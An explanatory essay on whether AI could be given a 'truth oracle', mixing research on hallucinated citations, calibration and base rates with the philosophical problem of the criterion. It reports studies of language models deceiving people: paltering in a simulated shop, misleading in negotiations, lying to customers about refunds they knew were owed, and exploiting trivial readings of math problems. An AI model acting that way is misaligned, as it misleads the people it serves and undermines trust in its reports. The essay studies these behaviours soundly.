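# Can an AI system be given a procedure that reliably separates true claims from false ones?

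## What is a truth oracle, and who wants one?

A truth oracle is an idealised procedure that correctly labels every claim in its domain true or false. Nobody has built one for claims in general, and logic and philosophy both give reasons to doubt that anybody could. The idea has come back because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce false sentences as smoothly as true ones. A recurring proposal is that AI would become reliable if some algorithm sorted true claims from false ones. Such an algorithm might be useful without being perfect. The broader term "truth sorter" covers any procedure or system that labels claims true, false or undecided, whether or not it is always right.

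### Two citations that look alike

Suppose a researcher asks a model for two papers on sleep and memory, and the model makes one of them up, with a sensible title, believable authors and the name of a real journal. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that invented references are correctly formatted, fit their context and look almost exactly like real ones until someone looks them up. Lawyers have the same trouble with invented court cases. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware issued $3,000 sanctions against two attorneys over a brief that contained AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

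In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how often this happens in science. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly preprints, and estimated that 146,932 invented references entered the collections they studied in 2025 alone. Affected papers typically had one or two invented references in a list of real ones, and few had mostly invented ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models return a mix of real and invented papers and that authors copy some of them without checking. They did not measure this directly, but it fits the pattern.

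The proposal is to put a truth sorter between the model and the user. Sorting is difficult even for citations, where a paper either exists or doesn't. In the audit, a search of two large databases matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then cleaned up references, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest, but the references still unmatched included real works with mangled titles and works that no database had indexed. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched rate exceeded its level before chatbots, without declaring any single reference fake.

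A citation can be wrong even when the paper exists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real papers cited with the wrong authors, year or venue. A sorter that checked only for existence would accept the second kind. An index of titles also can't show whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it.

### What counts as a claim

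A claim is a statement definite enough to be true or false. Many ordinary sentences aren't definite enough on their own. "It is raining," for example, is true or false only for a particular place and time, which context usually supplies.

Vagueness is harder to fix. The sentence "It will happen around 2pm" is true if the event happens at 2:04 and false if it happens at 5:00, but it is unclear whether it is true if the event happens at 2:25. Some philosophers hold that borderline sentences have no truth value, others that truth comes in degrees, and a minority that there is a sharp cut-off which nobody can locate. A procedure for sorting true claims from false ones has to follow one of these views or return "undecided".

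Aristotle asked whether a prediction such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false today, and philosophers still disagree. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a practical way to evaluate predictions without settling that question. If a system forecasts the weather for some day next year, an evaluator can judge the forecast as a probability now, by comparing the system's stated confidence with how often that weather occurs in that place and season, and leave its truth for later.

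For other questions, there is no agreed way to reach even a probability. Evans and colleagues mention how common life is in the observable universe and how minimum wage laws affect employment. People can confidently give opposite answers to these questions without anyone having made an obvious mistake. There is presumably a fact about how common life is, even though we don't know it. It is less clear that there are moral facts. Realists think "eating meat is wrong" is true or false in the way that other statements are, while expressivists think it expresses an attitude and describes nothing. A procedure that labels moral sentences true or false therefore assumes that the realists are right.

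As for truth itself, Evans and colleagues use a deliberately thin notion: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This tells us what it takes for the sentence to be true and nothing about how to find out. A test by which one can tell that a claim is true is a criterion of truth, and that is what a truth sorter would have to contain. (Whether anyone can justify such a test without already knowing some truths is a problem of its own.)

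Truth is different from belief, agreement, justification and likelihood, and the difference matters because every available test tracks something other than truth. When Copernicus published his book in 1543, it was true that the Earth goes round the Sun, but hardly anyone believed it. Learned opinion agreed on the opposite, and an astronomer was justified by the standards of the day in rejecting the claim. A careful person weighing the evidence might have put its probability at 20 per cent. A sorter that went by any of these four measures would have marked the claim false, or at best doubtful.

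### Models and their confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict an enormous body of writing. Then, in post-training, they train it further on example answers, people's ratings or checked results, until it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of just continuing a document.

Models can attach a confidence to each claim they make. A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its stated confidence matches the fraction of those claims that are true. For example, 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent confidence are true.

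A model can be calibrated without being able to separate true claims from false ones. If half the claims in a batch are true, a system that answers "50 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated but sorts nothing. It lacks resolution, the ability to give higher numbers to claims that are more likely to be true. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the system gave and *o* is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. But calculating the score requires someone to know the outcomes independently of the model.

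### Three meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" also causes some confusion because different fields use it differently. In computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, an oracle is an imaginary black box that correctly answers every question of some kind in a single step, including questions that no algorithm can settle. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939. Theorists assume the oracle is right, without explaining how it might work, and ask what else a computer could work out with its help.

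In AI safety, an oracle is a hypothetical AI system that acts in the world only by answering questions. This definition, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), does not guarantee that the answers are true. The three examined whether the restriction would make a superintelligent system safe, and they found considerable difficulties even so.

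In machine learning, an oracle is whoever a training procedure queries for the correct label, very often a person marking examples. Developers treat these labels as ground truth, meaning the answers they train or test a system against, even though the labels can be wrong.

Proposals for a truth oracle tend to conflate three ideas. They describe a machine that would answer questions, would be built from labels, and would be infallible, as Turing simply assumed his oracle to be.

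### Who has asked for one

*Truthful AI* makes the most careful case for something like a truth oracle. It distinguishes truthfulness from honesty, which people often confuse. An AI system is truthful if, for every statement *S*, it states *S* only if *S* is true. It is honest if it states *S* only if it believes *S*, so an honest system can still be wrong about a great deal. An honest system that is also "undeluded", meaning that everything it believes is true, must be truthful.

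Evans and colleagues argue for requiring truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a system's claims can be checked against the world, while checking its honesty requires some account of what it believes. They also argue that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. I think the second argument is stronger in principle, though it depends on training being able to change a system's beliefs easily enough.

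A system that never speaks counts as truthful and honest, and a sorter that answers "undecided" to everything never errs. So a second requirement is that the system state the truth when asked. Evans and colleagues compare the two requirements to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound method proves only truths and a complete one proves all of them.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. It stops short of asking for an oracle, on the grounds that perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice. On contested questions, a system could say almost anything if it expressed enough doubt. This standard is sensible, but it still needs evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the system does. Evaluators who don't must either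 penalise claims they cannot check or take them on trust.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for an AI that honestly estimates how probable claims are and has no goals of its own.

"Truth-seeking" is a looser term than "truthful" or "honest". *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* defines it as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge beliefs it acquired in training. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot from 1543 that has learned from church texts. Asked about Copernicus, a dishonest version suspects he is right but denies it to please a clergyman. An honest version says he is wrong because its training has led it to believe the Pope. A truth-seeking version recognizes that astronomical observations are better evidence than papal announcements and asks what the theory predicts. The paper also measures several ways models fail at truth-seeking,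 such as confirmation bias and parroting common wisdom, and finds that training against one failure seldom helps with another. If that finding holds up, truth-seeking is a set of separate habits, and a developer could not simply increase it as a single trait.

Elon Musk made the phrase "maximum truth-seeking AI" famous. In a spring 2023 interview, he announced "TruthGPT", an AI of this kind that a new company, xAI, was to build (Bailey and Schneider, 2023, *AI Shouldn’t Decide What’s True*). He also complained that OpenAI's chatbot was too "politically correct". In this usage, truth is largely what a model would output if its makers weren't afraid of giving offence. That complaint is about candour, and a model built without that fear can still produce false statements, such as invented citations.

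A similar idea appears in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not slant their answers to favor dogmas, a category in which the order includes diversity, equity and inclusion.

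The order does not define truth, so readers have to infer what the order means by it from the examples. In one, an image model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which is a plain historical error. In another, a model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That answer is a moral judgement, though one most people would find absurd, and calling it untruthful assumes that moral judgements can be true or false and that the government knows which are true.

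In practice, the demand has mostly led to paperwork. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum requires agencies to obtain at least a vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may also ask for test scores on honesty or accuracy. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules, and the memorandum expires two years after its date unless OMB extends it.

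The policy was still in force in the autumn of 2026, though its wording varied somewhat. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a contract clause effective 19 October that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A Pentagon memo dated 20 October calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies template contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

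Will notes that under the GSA clause, the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model's "truthfulness". Such an assessment either sorts true claims from false ones or compares the model's answers with an answer key, and in either case some official or contractor decides what the right answers are.

Bailey and Schneider argue that AI should never be used to decide what is true. A chatbot gives readers a few finished paragraphs, where a search engine gave them a list of sites to compare, so they do less of the judging themselves. They add that a belief needs a transparent justification to count as knowledge, and that nobody can find one by inspecting billions of numerical parameters. An authoritarian government or a careless company could also train a model to repeat its own views and present it as the voice of reason.

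The argument from transparency is weaker than it seems, because people rightly trust thermometers they can't explain if those thermometers have a good record. But that record comes from checking readings against other instruments. On contested questions of politics or history, there is often no independent check that all sides accept, and the sides may not even agree on which questions are contested.

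The worry about control is harder to answer, and the advocates of truthful AI share it. Evans and colleagues warn that making any one mechanism the arbiter of truth could lead to propaganda or censorship, or could entrench today's mistakes. They want many judgements to stay provisional, with evaluators revisiting them as evidence changes. Better accuracy would not remove this danger and might increase it, since people stop checking a source that is nearly always right.

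## How good would a truth sorter have to be, and what would it fix?

Neither Elon Musk's TruthGPT announcement nor the executive order included an acceptable error rate. A truth sorter is a kind of measuring instrument, and as with a thermometer, its users would want to know its range and typical error.

### The specification

The first thing to specify is the domain. Even in a domain as narrow as citation checking, it can be unclear what counts as false. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared citation checkers on 2,526 real and fake references, and had to decide whether a real paper listed with the wrong conference counts as a fake. Conferences haven't agreed on this, and scoring such cases differently changed which checker ranked first. Wider domains also include vague and disputed claims. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*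 (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) sets these aside by assuming that every statement is either accurate or inaccurate.

A specification also needs two error rates. The false pass rate is the share of false claims that the sorter accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. It needs both because a designer can usually lower one by raising the other. In the citation test, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the fake references but also flagged 70% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the real references but missed more than half of the fakes. These rates also vary with the instructions. Rewording them changed the same model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

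A sorter may also leave some claims undecided, and its results then depend on how users treat those claims. Kim and colleagues wrote both the test and one of the checkers, so that checker's scores are probably flattering. It left 14% of references undecided and caught 99% of the fakes among the rest. When they counted every undecided reference as real, the share of fakes caught fell to 82%. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which evaluates a checker that traces numbers in AI-written papers back to their evidence, therefore reports "coverage", the share of all claims that the checker certifies.

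Each verdict also takes resources, mostly people's time. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. The median attempt to prove or refute one cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round. The team didn't attempt a proper review of the results, which would have required specialists in each field.

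Finally, some claims come from people trying to get them past the sorter. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models work together over several rounds to write convincing evidence for falsehoods. The seven models they tested resisted plain misinformation, but the crafted evidence raised their belief scores in the falsehoods by 93% on average. A low error rate on ordinary claims therefore gives little assurance when an opponent picks the claims. An AI system rewarded when the sorter accepts its claims can become such an opponent without anyone intending it.

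### What a perfect oracle could do

If both error rates were zero and the oracle never abstained, it could supply almost any answer that someone can write down, even though each of its replies is only yes or no.

A detective with a truth sorter could find the one guilty person among a million suspects by submitting twenty claims. The detective numbers the suspects in binary, which takes twenty digits (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and submits one claim for each digit, starting with "the culprit's number has a 1 in the first place". The verdicts give the culprit's number, digit by digit. Doubling the number of suspects adds only one claim.

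The method also works for text. If a page holds 3,000 characters from a set of 64, each character takes six verdicts (2⁶ = 64), and 18,000 verdicts dictate the whole page. A mathematician could submit "this conjecture has a proof that fits on one page" and, after a yes, extract the alphabetically first such proof digit by digit. (Without "alphabetically first", the claims wouldn't be definite, since several proofs might fit.)

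This works only because the oracle can check claims about an answer nobody has seen yet. With a sorter that can only check finished candidates, such as a proof checker, the detective might have to submit the suspects one at a time.

It is also fragile. If each verdict is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all twenty are right only about 36 per cent of the time, and one wrong digit is enough to identify an innocent person. Asking each question several times helps only if the oracle doesn't make the same mistake each time.

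### The same sorter on two batches of claims

Suppose a sorter never abstains and correctly labels 95 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones. The table shows its expected results on a batch of fairly reliable claims and on a batch of mostly false conjectures.

| | 100 claims, 10 of them false | 1,000 conjectures, 1 of them true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims passed | 85.5 | 0.95 |
| False claims passed | 0.5 | 49.95 |
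| Share of passed claims that are true | 99.4% | 1.9% |

The sorter cuts the share of falsehoods among the reliable claims from one in ten to about one in 170, but it also rejects 4.5 true claims. It passes about 51 of the conjectures, and roughly 50 of those are false.

By Bayes' rule, if a fraction *t* of the claims are true, and the sorter passes a fraction *a* of the true claims and *b* of the false ones, the share of passed claims that are true is *ta* / (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*). To make a passed conjecture 95 per cent likely to be true, the designer would have to cut the false pass rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 20,000. Ignoring *t* and trusting the sorter's reported accuracy is the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures its effects in a working dataset.

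Because fake citations are rare, most of the citations a checker flags may be real. Kim and colleagues took 2% as a realistic share of fake references in conference submissions. At that rate, about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. The rest would be false accusations that an author had invented a paper.

Research mathematics looks more like the batch of conjectures. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could determine whether 200 of these were correct, and found 137 of the 200 fundamentally flawed. Even so, the verifier spared the team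 from reading almost 500 answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the proportion of flawed answers would be different today.

### Long arguments

Small errors also accumulate. If each step of a 100-step argument independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the argument is sound only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, but it doesn't give a reason to believe it. For the argument to be sound 95 per cent of the time, each step could have no more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong.

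An imperfect sorter could do a lot of good here. If the 95 per cent sorter checks every step, and the system redoes any step that fails until a version passes, about one passed step in 1,900 is wrong. The whole argument is then sound about 95 per cent of the time.

That calculation optimistically assumes that each attempt and each check errs independently. A system that has misunderstood a problem will often make the same mistake on its second try, and a sorter built from a similar model may miss the mistake for the same reason. Eigner, Süli and Hollós point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that even programs written independently tend to fail together.

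### True statements that mislead

Even a sorter that was never wrong would pass true statements that leave people with false beliefs.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania estimated how much harm such statements did during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They asked thousands of people how headlines from 130 news stories affected their willingness to be vaccinated, then used the answers to predict the effect of 13,206 links on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per user, according to *Study*, CIDRAP's news report on the research. Unflagged links that implied vaccines were harmful lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine".

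False posts did more damage per view, as the study's lead author, Jennifer Allen, explains in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, but far fewer people saw them. The effects are predictions from a survey, and fact-checkers must have missed some falsehoods in the unflagged group. Still, a perfect sorter would have labeled the doctor story true, because the doctor did die. The headline just didn't indicate how rare such deaths were.

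*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception by language models, distinguishes between fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", the use of technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Deliberate pragmatic distortion is also called paltering. For example, a financial adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk.

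Training can make this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama models before and after training on human feedback, in a simulated shop where the assistant knew the products' features and the customer saw only prices. After training, paltering was more common and almost twice as damaging to customers' choices, while the harm from each unverified claim hardly changed. These were old, small models, but *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found a similar pattern when five newer ones bargained with private information. They consistently misled the other side or withheld useful facts, but rarely lied outright, according to the main AI judge. A second judge found outright lies more often. Some of this is ordinary bargaining, and human sellers hold things back too.

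An oracle with a wide enough domain could help here, if someone submitted the right claim. A regulator could submit "most people who read this advert will underestimate the risk" instead of each sentence of the advert. But somebody has to think of that claim, and decide which readers and which risks matter. Somebody also has to ask whether a statement is relevant, because "seven is a prime number" would pass as true even as a reply to a patient asking about chest pain.

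### Correct answers to the wrong question

Only 13 of the 63 technically correct answers that Feng and colleagues found addressed the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 relied on a reading he didn't intend, which often made the problem trivial. Sometimes the cause was the wording in the database, and in one case it was Erdős's own wording.

Jenne and colleagues saw the same thing with much newer models, even after telling them to read each conjecture as its proposers intended. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another offered a graph with one point and labelled it a "literal counterexample". The people who posed those conjectures probably assumed that such cases didn't count.

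A question can also have no single answer until someone clarifies it. "The largest value is 0.37" may be true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. In a small demonstration, Eigner and colleagues split an ambiguous mathematical claim into two readings, then used software to prove one and refute the other. A single verdict on the original claim would have depended on a guess about which reading its author meant.

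*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that making proof checking effortless does not reduce the burden of verifying a body of knowledge. That seems too strong, since someone who no longer has to look for logical errors has less to do. But the Erdős project gives the claim some support, because the slowest part was finding out whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question.

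### Knowing what is true and acting on it

A system can have the right answer and still tell people something false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested this with simulated customer service. Each model first answered a neutral question about whether a customer was owed something, such as a refund. If it answered correctly, it then dealt with the customer under instructions that gave it a business reason to refuse but did not tell it to lie. Across 18 models, the agents made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about half the time.

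Giving these agents a truth oracle to consult would have changed little, because they had already shown they knew what the customer was owed. Using the oracle to check their messages before the customer saw them would have blocked the false claims, but the agents could still have refused the refund or not mentioned it.

The same gap appears in any decision. An oracle could confirm that a plan will raise profits by 10% and put 200 people out of work, and the company would still have to decide whether to go ahead. If there are moral truths and the oracle covers them, it could also confirm that the plan is wrong, but the company might go ahead even knowing that.

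### What a partial sorter is good for

People rarely need a perfect sorter. They often need one that saves them work and abstains when it can't tell.

Screening is the clearest case. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a model trained to find hallucinations in peer reviews of scientific papers. Out of 1,161 real reviews, it flagged 272 for a person to read, including all 20 that annotators had found to contain hallucinations. More than nine in ten of its flags were wrong, but the reader could skip 889 reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, found 17 of the 20 with about three false alarms. Which is better depends on whether avoiding a missed case is worth the extra reading. Twenty cases is a small sample, and a sorter that misses one in ten would still catch all 20 about an eighth of the time.

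A partial sorter also suits work where most claims are already true and mistakes are easy to undo, such as checking a first draft. It is useful, too, in searches where no answer is better than a wrong one. Jenne and colleagues told their models that a proof with a gap was far worse than an honest "unresolved", and the models left 75 of the 200 conjectures unresolved. If the models had produced faulty proofs for those 75 instead, a mathematician could have spent months checking them.

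A truth sorter is poorly suited to cases where one verdict triggers something serious, such as a misconduct charge, without a person looking at the evidence. It also fails when it abstains on the claims that matter. A doctor worried about a new combination of drugs gains nothing from a sorter that is reliable on every combination in the textbook but abstains on the rest.

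## Can a test of truth be justified without already knowing what is true?

Anyone who reports that a procedure classifies 95 per cent of claims correctly must already know which of those claims are true. If they learned this from another test, they need to explain how they know that test is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The oldest surviving statement of it comes from Sextus Empiricus, a physician and sceptic of the late second century.

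### The wheel

Sextus was arguing against two schools that thought they had a criterion of truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains, the Epicureans relied on sense impressions, feelings and preconceptions, which they accepted without proof. The Stoics relied on "cognitive impressions", which they thought were so clear and distinct that they guaranteed their own truth. Both schools then used their criterion to work out less obvious matters.

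The trouble starts with disagreement. People disagree about what is true, so they need a criterion, but they also disagree about which criterion is right. The right one is the one that picks out true beliefs, and to see which one does that, they would have to know already which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reduces the problem to two assumptions:

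1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

Suppose we can gain knowledge from a source only if we already know that the source is reliable, and we can learn that it is reliable only by using some source. Each requirement sounds reasonable, but together they make knowledge impossible. Checking eyesight against touch doesn't help, because we would first have to know that touch is reliable. We have a finite number of sources, so the checking eventually returns to one we have already used. Montaigne, who revived the argument in the sixteenth century, called this being "on the wheel."

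In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus also argues that we can't end the demand for proof by simply assuming that a source is reliable, because if one person may assume something without proof, an opponent has an equal right to assume the opposite.

Sextus Empiricus compared the mind to someone who has never met Socrates and so can't tell whether a portrait of him is a good likeness. The mind, he argued, has only its impressions and can't compare them with the things themselves.

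Sextus set the arguments for and against a criterion of truth against each other and suspended judgement. He did not conclude that there is no criterion, because that claim would also have needed support. In daily life he went by appearances, eating when hungry, following local customs and practising a trade.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can suspend judgement about whether they have a criterion of truth and still have one. If the Epicureans were right that the senses are such a criterion, Sextus had one as long as his senses worked, even though he suspended judgement about it.

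### Kant's argument against a general test

Immanuel Kant makes a separate argument, involving neither a regress nor a circle, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He accepts that truth is the agreement of knowledge with its object, but he thinks it is absurd to ask for a general and certain test of truth. He says the person who asks for one and the person who tries to supply it are like one man milking a he-goat while another holds a sieve underneath.

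Gila Sher, in *Lessons on Truth from Kant* (2017), sets out the reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. A claim is true if it agrees with its own particular object.
2. A general criterion would have to hold for every claim, whatever its object.
3. Such a criterion would therefore have to ignore the content of claims, meaning what each one is about.
4. But the truth of a claim depends on exactly that content.
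5. So no criterion can be both general and sufficient.

Sher quotes a modern version by the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Penguins waddle" is true because penguins waddle, and "snow is white" is true because snow is white. Finding out about penguins has almost nothing in common with finding out about snow, so it is hard to see how a single procedure could cover both.

Logic comes closest to being a general test of truth, but Kant thought it could only show that claims are false. A claim that contradicts itself is false, whatever it is about, but a claim such as "snow is green" can be false without breaking any rule of logic.

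The doubtful part of the argument is that a general criterion must ignore content. Long multiplication works for any two numbers, but its result depends on which numbers they are. A truth sorter could likewise accept any claim and judge each one by its content.

Kant has a good answer to this, though. Long multiplication needs nothing except the two numbers, whereas the sentence "penguins waddle" doesn't contain the information needed to check it. Somebody has to watch some penguins. Kant says that we must first get reliable information independently of logic, and only then can we use logic to test how it hangs together. (Mathematical claims need no penguins, but undecidable questions limit algorithms there in a different way.)

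The argument shows that no test can work from the form of claims alone, and that a test for all claims would need reliable information about everything that claims can be about. It doesn't quite establish Kant's claim that a general test is self-contradictory. Sher adds that the argument leaves room for informative theories of truth, as long as nobody expects such a theory to separate true claims from false ones.

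### Popper on doing without a criterion

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, agreed that there is no criterion of truth but thought inquiry could do without one. Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) summarises an essay he added to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1962. In the essay, he argued against relativism, the view that the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because nobody can choose between them rationally. Popper thought people became relativists because they demanded a criterion of truth and despaired when they couldn't find one.

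Popper treated truth as a "regulative principle", an aim that guides inquiry even if no one can tell when they have reached it. He compared it to a mountain peak that is nearly always in cloud. A climber may not know whether he is on the summit or a lower peak, but the summit still exists, and he can often tell that he hasn't reached it.

Popper drew support from the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed how to define "true" for a formal language without giving any way to find out which of its sentences are true. *Is it True What They Say About Tarski?* (1976) quotes a passage in which Popper says Tarski's greatest achievement was to rehabilitate the idea of truth as correspondence to the facts.

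Popper argued that people can make progress without a criterion of truth by looking for errors. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, but a true conclusion does not show whether the premises are true. For example, the claim that all metals sink in water could still be false after a thousand samples have sunk, but one floating lump of lithium refutes it.

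The refutation works only if the chemist accepts that the lump is a metal and that it really floated, and someone could ask how the chemist knows either claim. Popper recognized this. He held that observations depend on theories and are not a foundation for anything, and that inquirers have to treat much of their knowledge as unproblematic for the time being. So his method still needs some accepted claims to start from, but it doesn't require them to be certain.

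Karl Popper thought that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, as Newton's physics seems closer than Aristotle's. His formal definition of this idea failed because, as Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed in 1974, it implies that no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. The idea is still plausible, but it has proved hard to state exactly.

### Three places to start

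If inquirers have to accept something provisionally, they need to decide what to accept. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) distinguishes the question "what do we know?" from the question "how are we to decide whether we know?" Answering either would help answer the other, but it is difficult to get a first answer.

Roderick Chisholm, who did more than anyone to revive the problem in the twentieth century, explains it with an image from Descartes. Someone wants to remove the bad apples from a pile before they spoil the rest. This is easy, because people already know how a bad apple looks and tastes. Sorting beliefs in the same way requires already knowing what a bad belief looks like, which is what the sorting was supposed to reveal.

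Some philosophers, whom Chisholm calls methodists, begin with a method. His example is John Locke, who held that a belief is credible only if it derives from sense experience. Chisholm objects that this rule is sweeping but arbitrary, because Locke never explained how he arrived at it. The rule also discards too much, since David Hume applied it strictly and was left knowing little beyond his own sensations. It seems more likely that the rule is wrong than that nobody knows whether there are trees.

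Chisholm starts with particular things that people know, and calls this approach particularism. His favourite example is G. E. Moore, who thought it more certain that he had a hand than that any philosophical theory denying it was true. A particularist collects cases like this and works out rules that fit them. One such rule, which Chisholm takes from St Augustine, is to trust the senses unless there is a reason to doubt them on that occasion, such as having been drugged.

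The remaining option is scepticism. A sceptic holds that neither question can be answered before the other, and so neither can be answered at all. (Philosophers don't agree that these are the only options. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that there are really only two, while Andrew Cling has counted eight besides scepticism.)

Chisholm openly admits a weakness in his own position. He writes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and he thinks this applies to sceptics as much as to anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that the sceptic assumes neither question can be answered independently of the other, and gives no reason for this that a particularist has to accept. This objection seems right about a sceptic who declares knowledge impossible, but it works less clearly against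 Sextus, who tried to borrow his premises from his opponents and make no claims of his own.

The positive case for particularism is weak. Chisholm's main argument is that we do know many things, which only restates particularism. Starting from obvious cases is also risky because what seems obvious changes. For example, it once seemed obvious that the Earth stood still.

Another philosopher, Paul Moser, claims to avoid begging the question by making the starting points revisable. In his version, people begin with their considered judgements, look for rules that explain them, and then correct both the judgements and the rules. But this still assumes some answer about what is true at the start, and a sceptic won't grant that even if the answer can be revised later.

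### Coherence

Coherentists start with some particular beliefs and some methods, giving neither priority, and adjust both until they support one another.

Suppose a birdwatcher in Scotland identifies birds by their song and records a nightingale in January. She also believes that nightingales spend the winter in Africa, so she has to revise something. She might cross out the entry, decide that song alone isn't enough when another species can sound similar, or do both. If she does both, she improves her notebook and her method together, without having to settle either one first.

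This is a fair description of how people improve their tests. Its obvious weakness as an answer to the sceptic is that a careful novelist can also produce a set of claims that support one another. Kant's point about logic applies to beliefs too, since they can fit together perfectly and still not fit the world. Coherentists usually reply that the system has to include observations, which keep arriving whether or not they fit the existing beliefs. That helps a great deal, but it also gives observations some authority that doesn't come from coherence.

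Some coherentists have come to believe that the problem remains. Cling defended coherentism in 1994 but had abandoned it for a sceptical position by 2009. Michael DePaul, who developed another version of coherentism, came to agree with Chisholm that every response to the problem begs the question.

In his version, Earl Conee tries to avoid this by starting from what seems true, without assuming that any of it is true. This approach could even end in scepticism, if reflection supported it. However, someone who reasons this way may use the same reasoning to conclude that it is a good way to reason. Philosophers disagree about whether using a method to support itself is harmless.

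### Sources that simply work

Reliabilists reject the assumption that we must know a source is reliable before we can learn from it. In the version given in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, a belief is justified if a highly reliable process produced it and the person has no "defeater", roughly a reason to distrust the belief. A child with working eyes who sees a dog knows that a dog is there, even if the child has never wondered whether eyesight is reliable.

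This avoids the circularity, and it fits the earlier point that Sextus might have had a criterion without knowing it. The difficulty arises when someone asks which sources are reliable.

William Alston examined the most natural way to test whether a source of beliefs is reliable, which is to check its track record. For sense perception, we could collect a sample of perceptual beliefs, check how many are true, and use that fraction to estimate how reliable perception is. But to check a belief that there was a cup on the table, somebody has to look again, so the argument relies on perception to show that perception is reliable.

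An argument that perception is reliable can rest on premises we have a right to accept only if perception is reliable. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circular reasoning because "perception is reliable" is not itself one of the premises.

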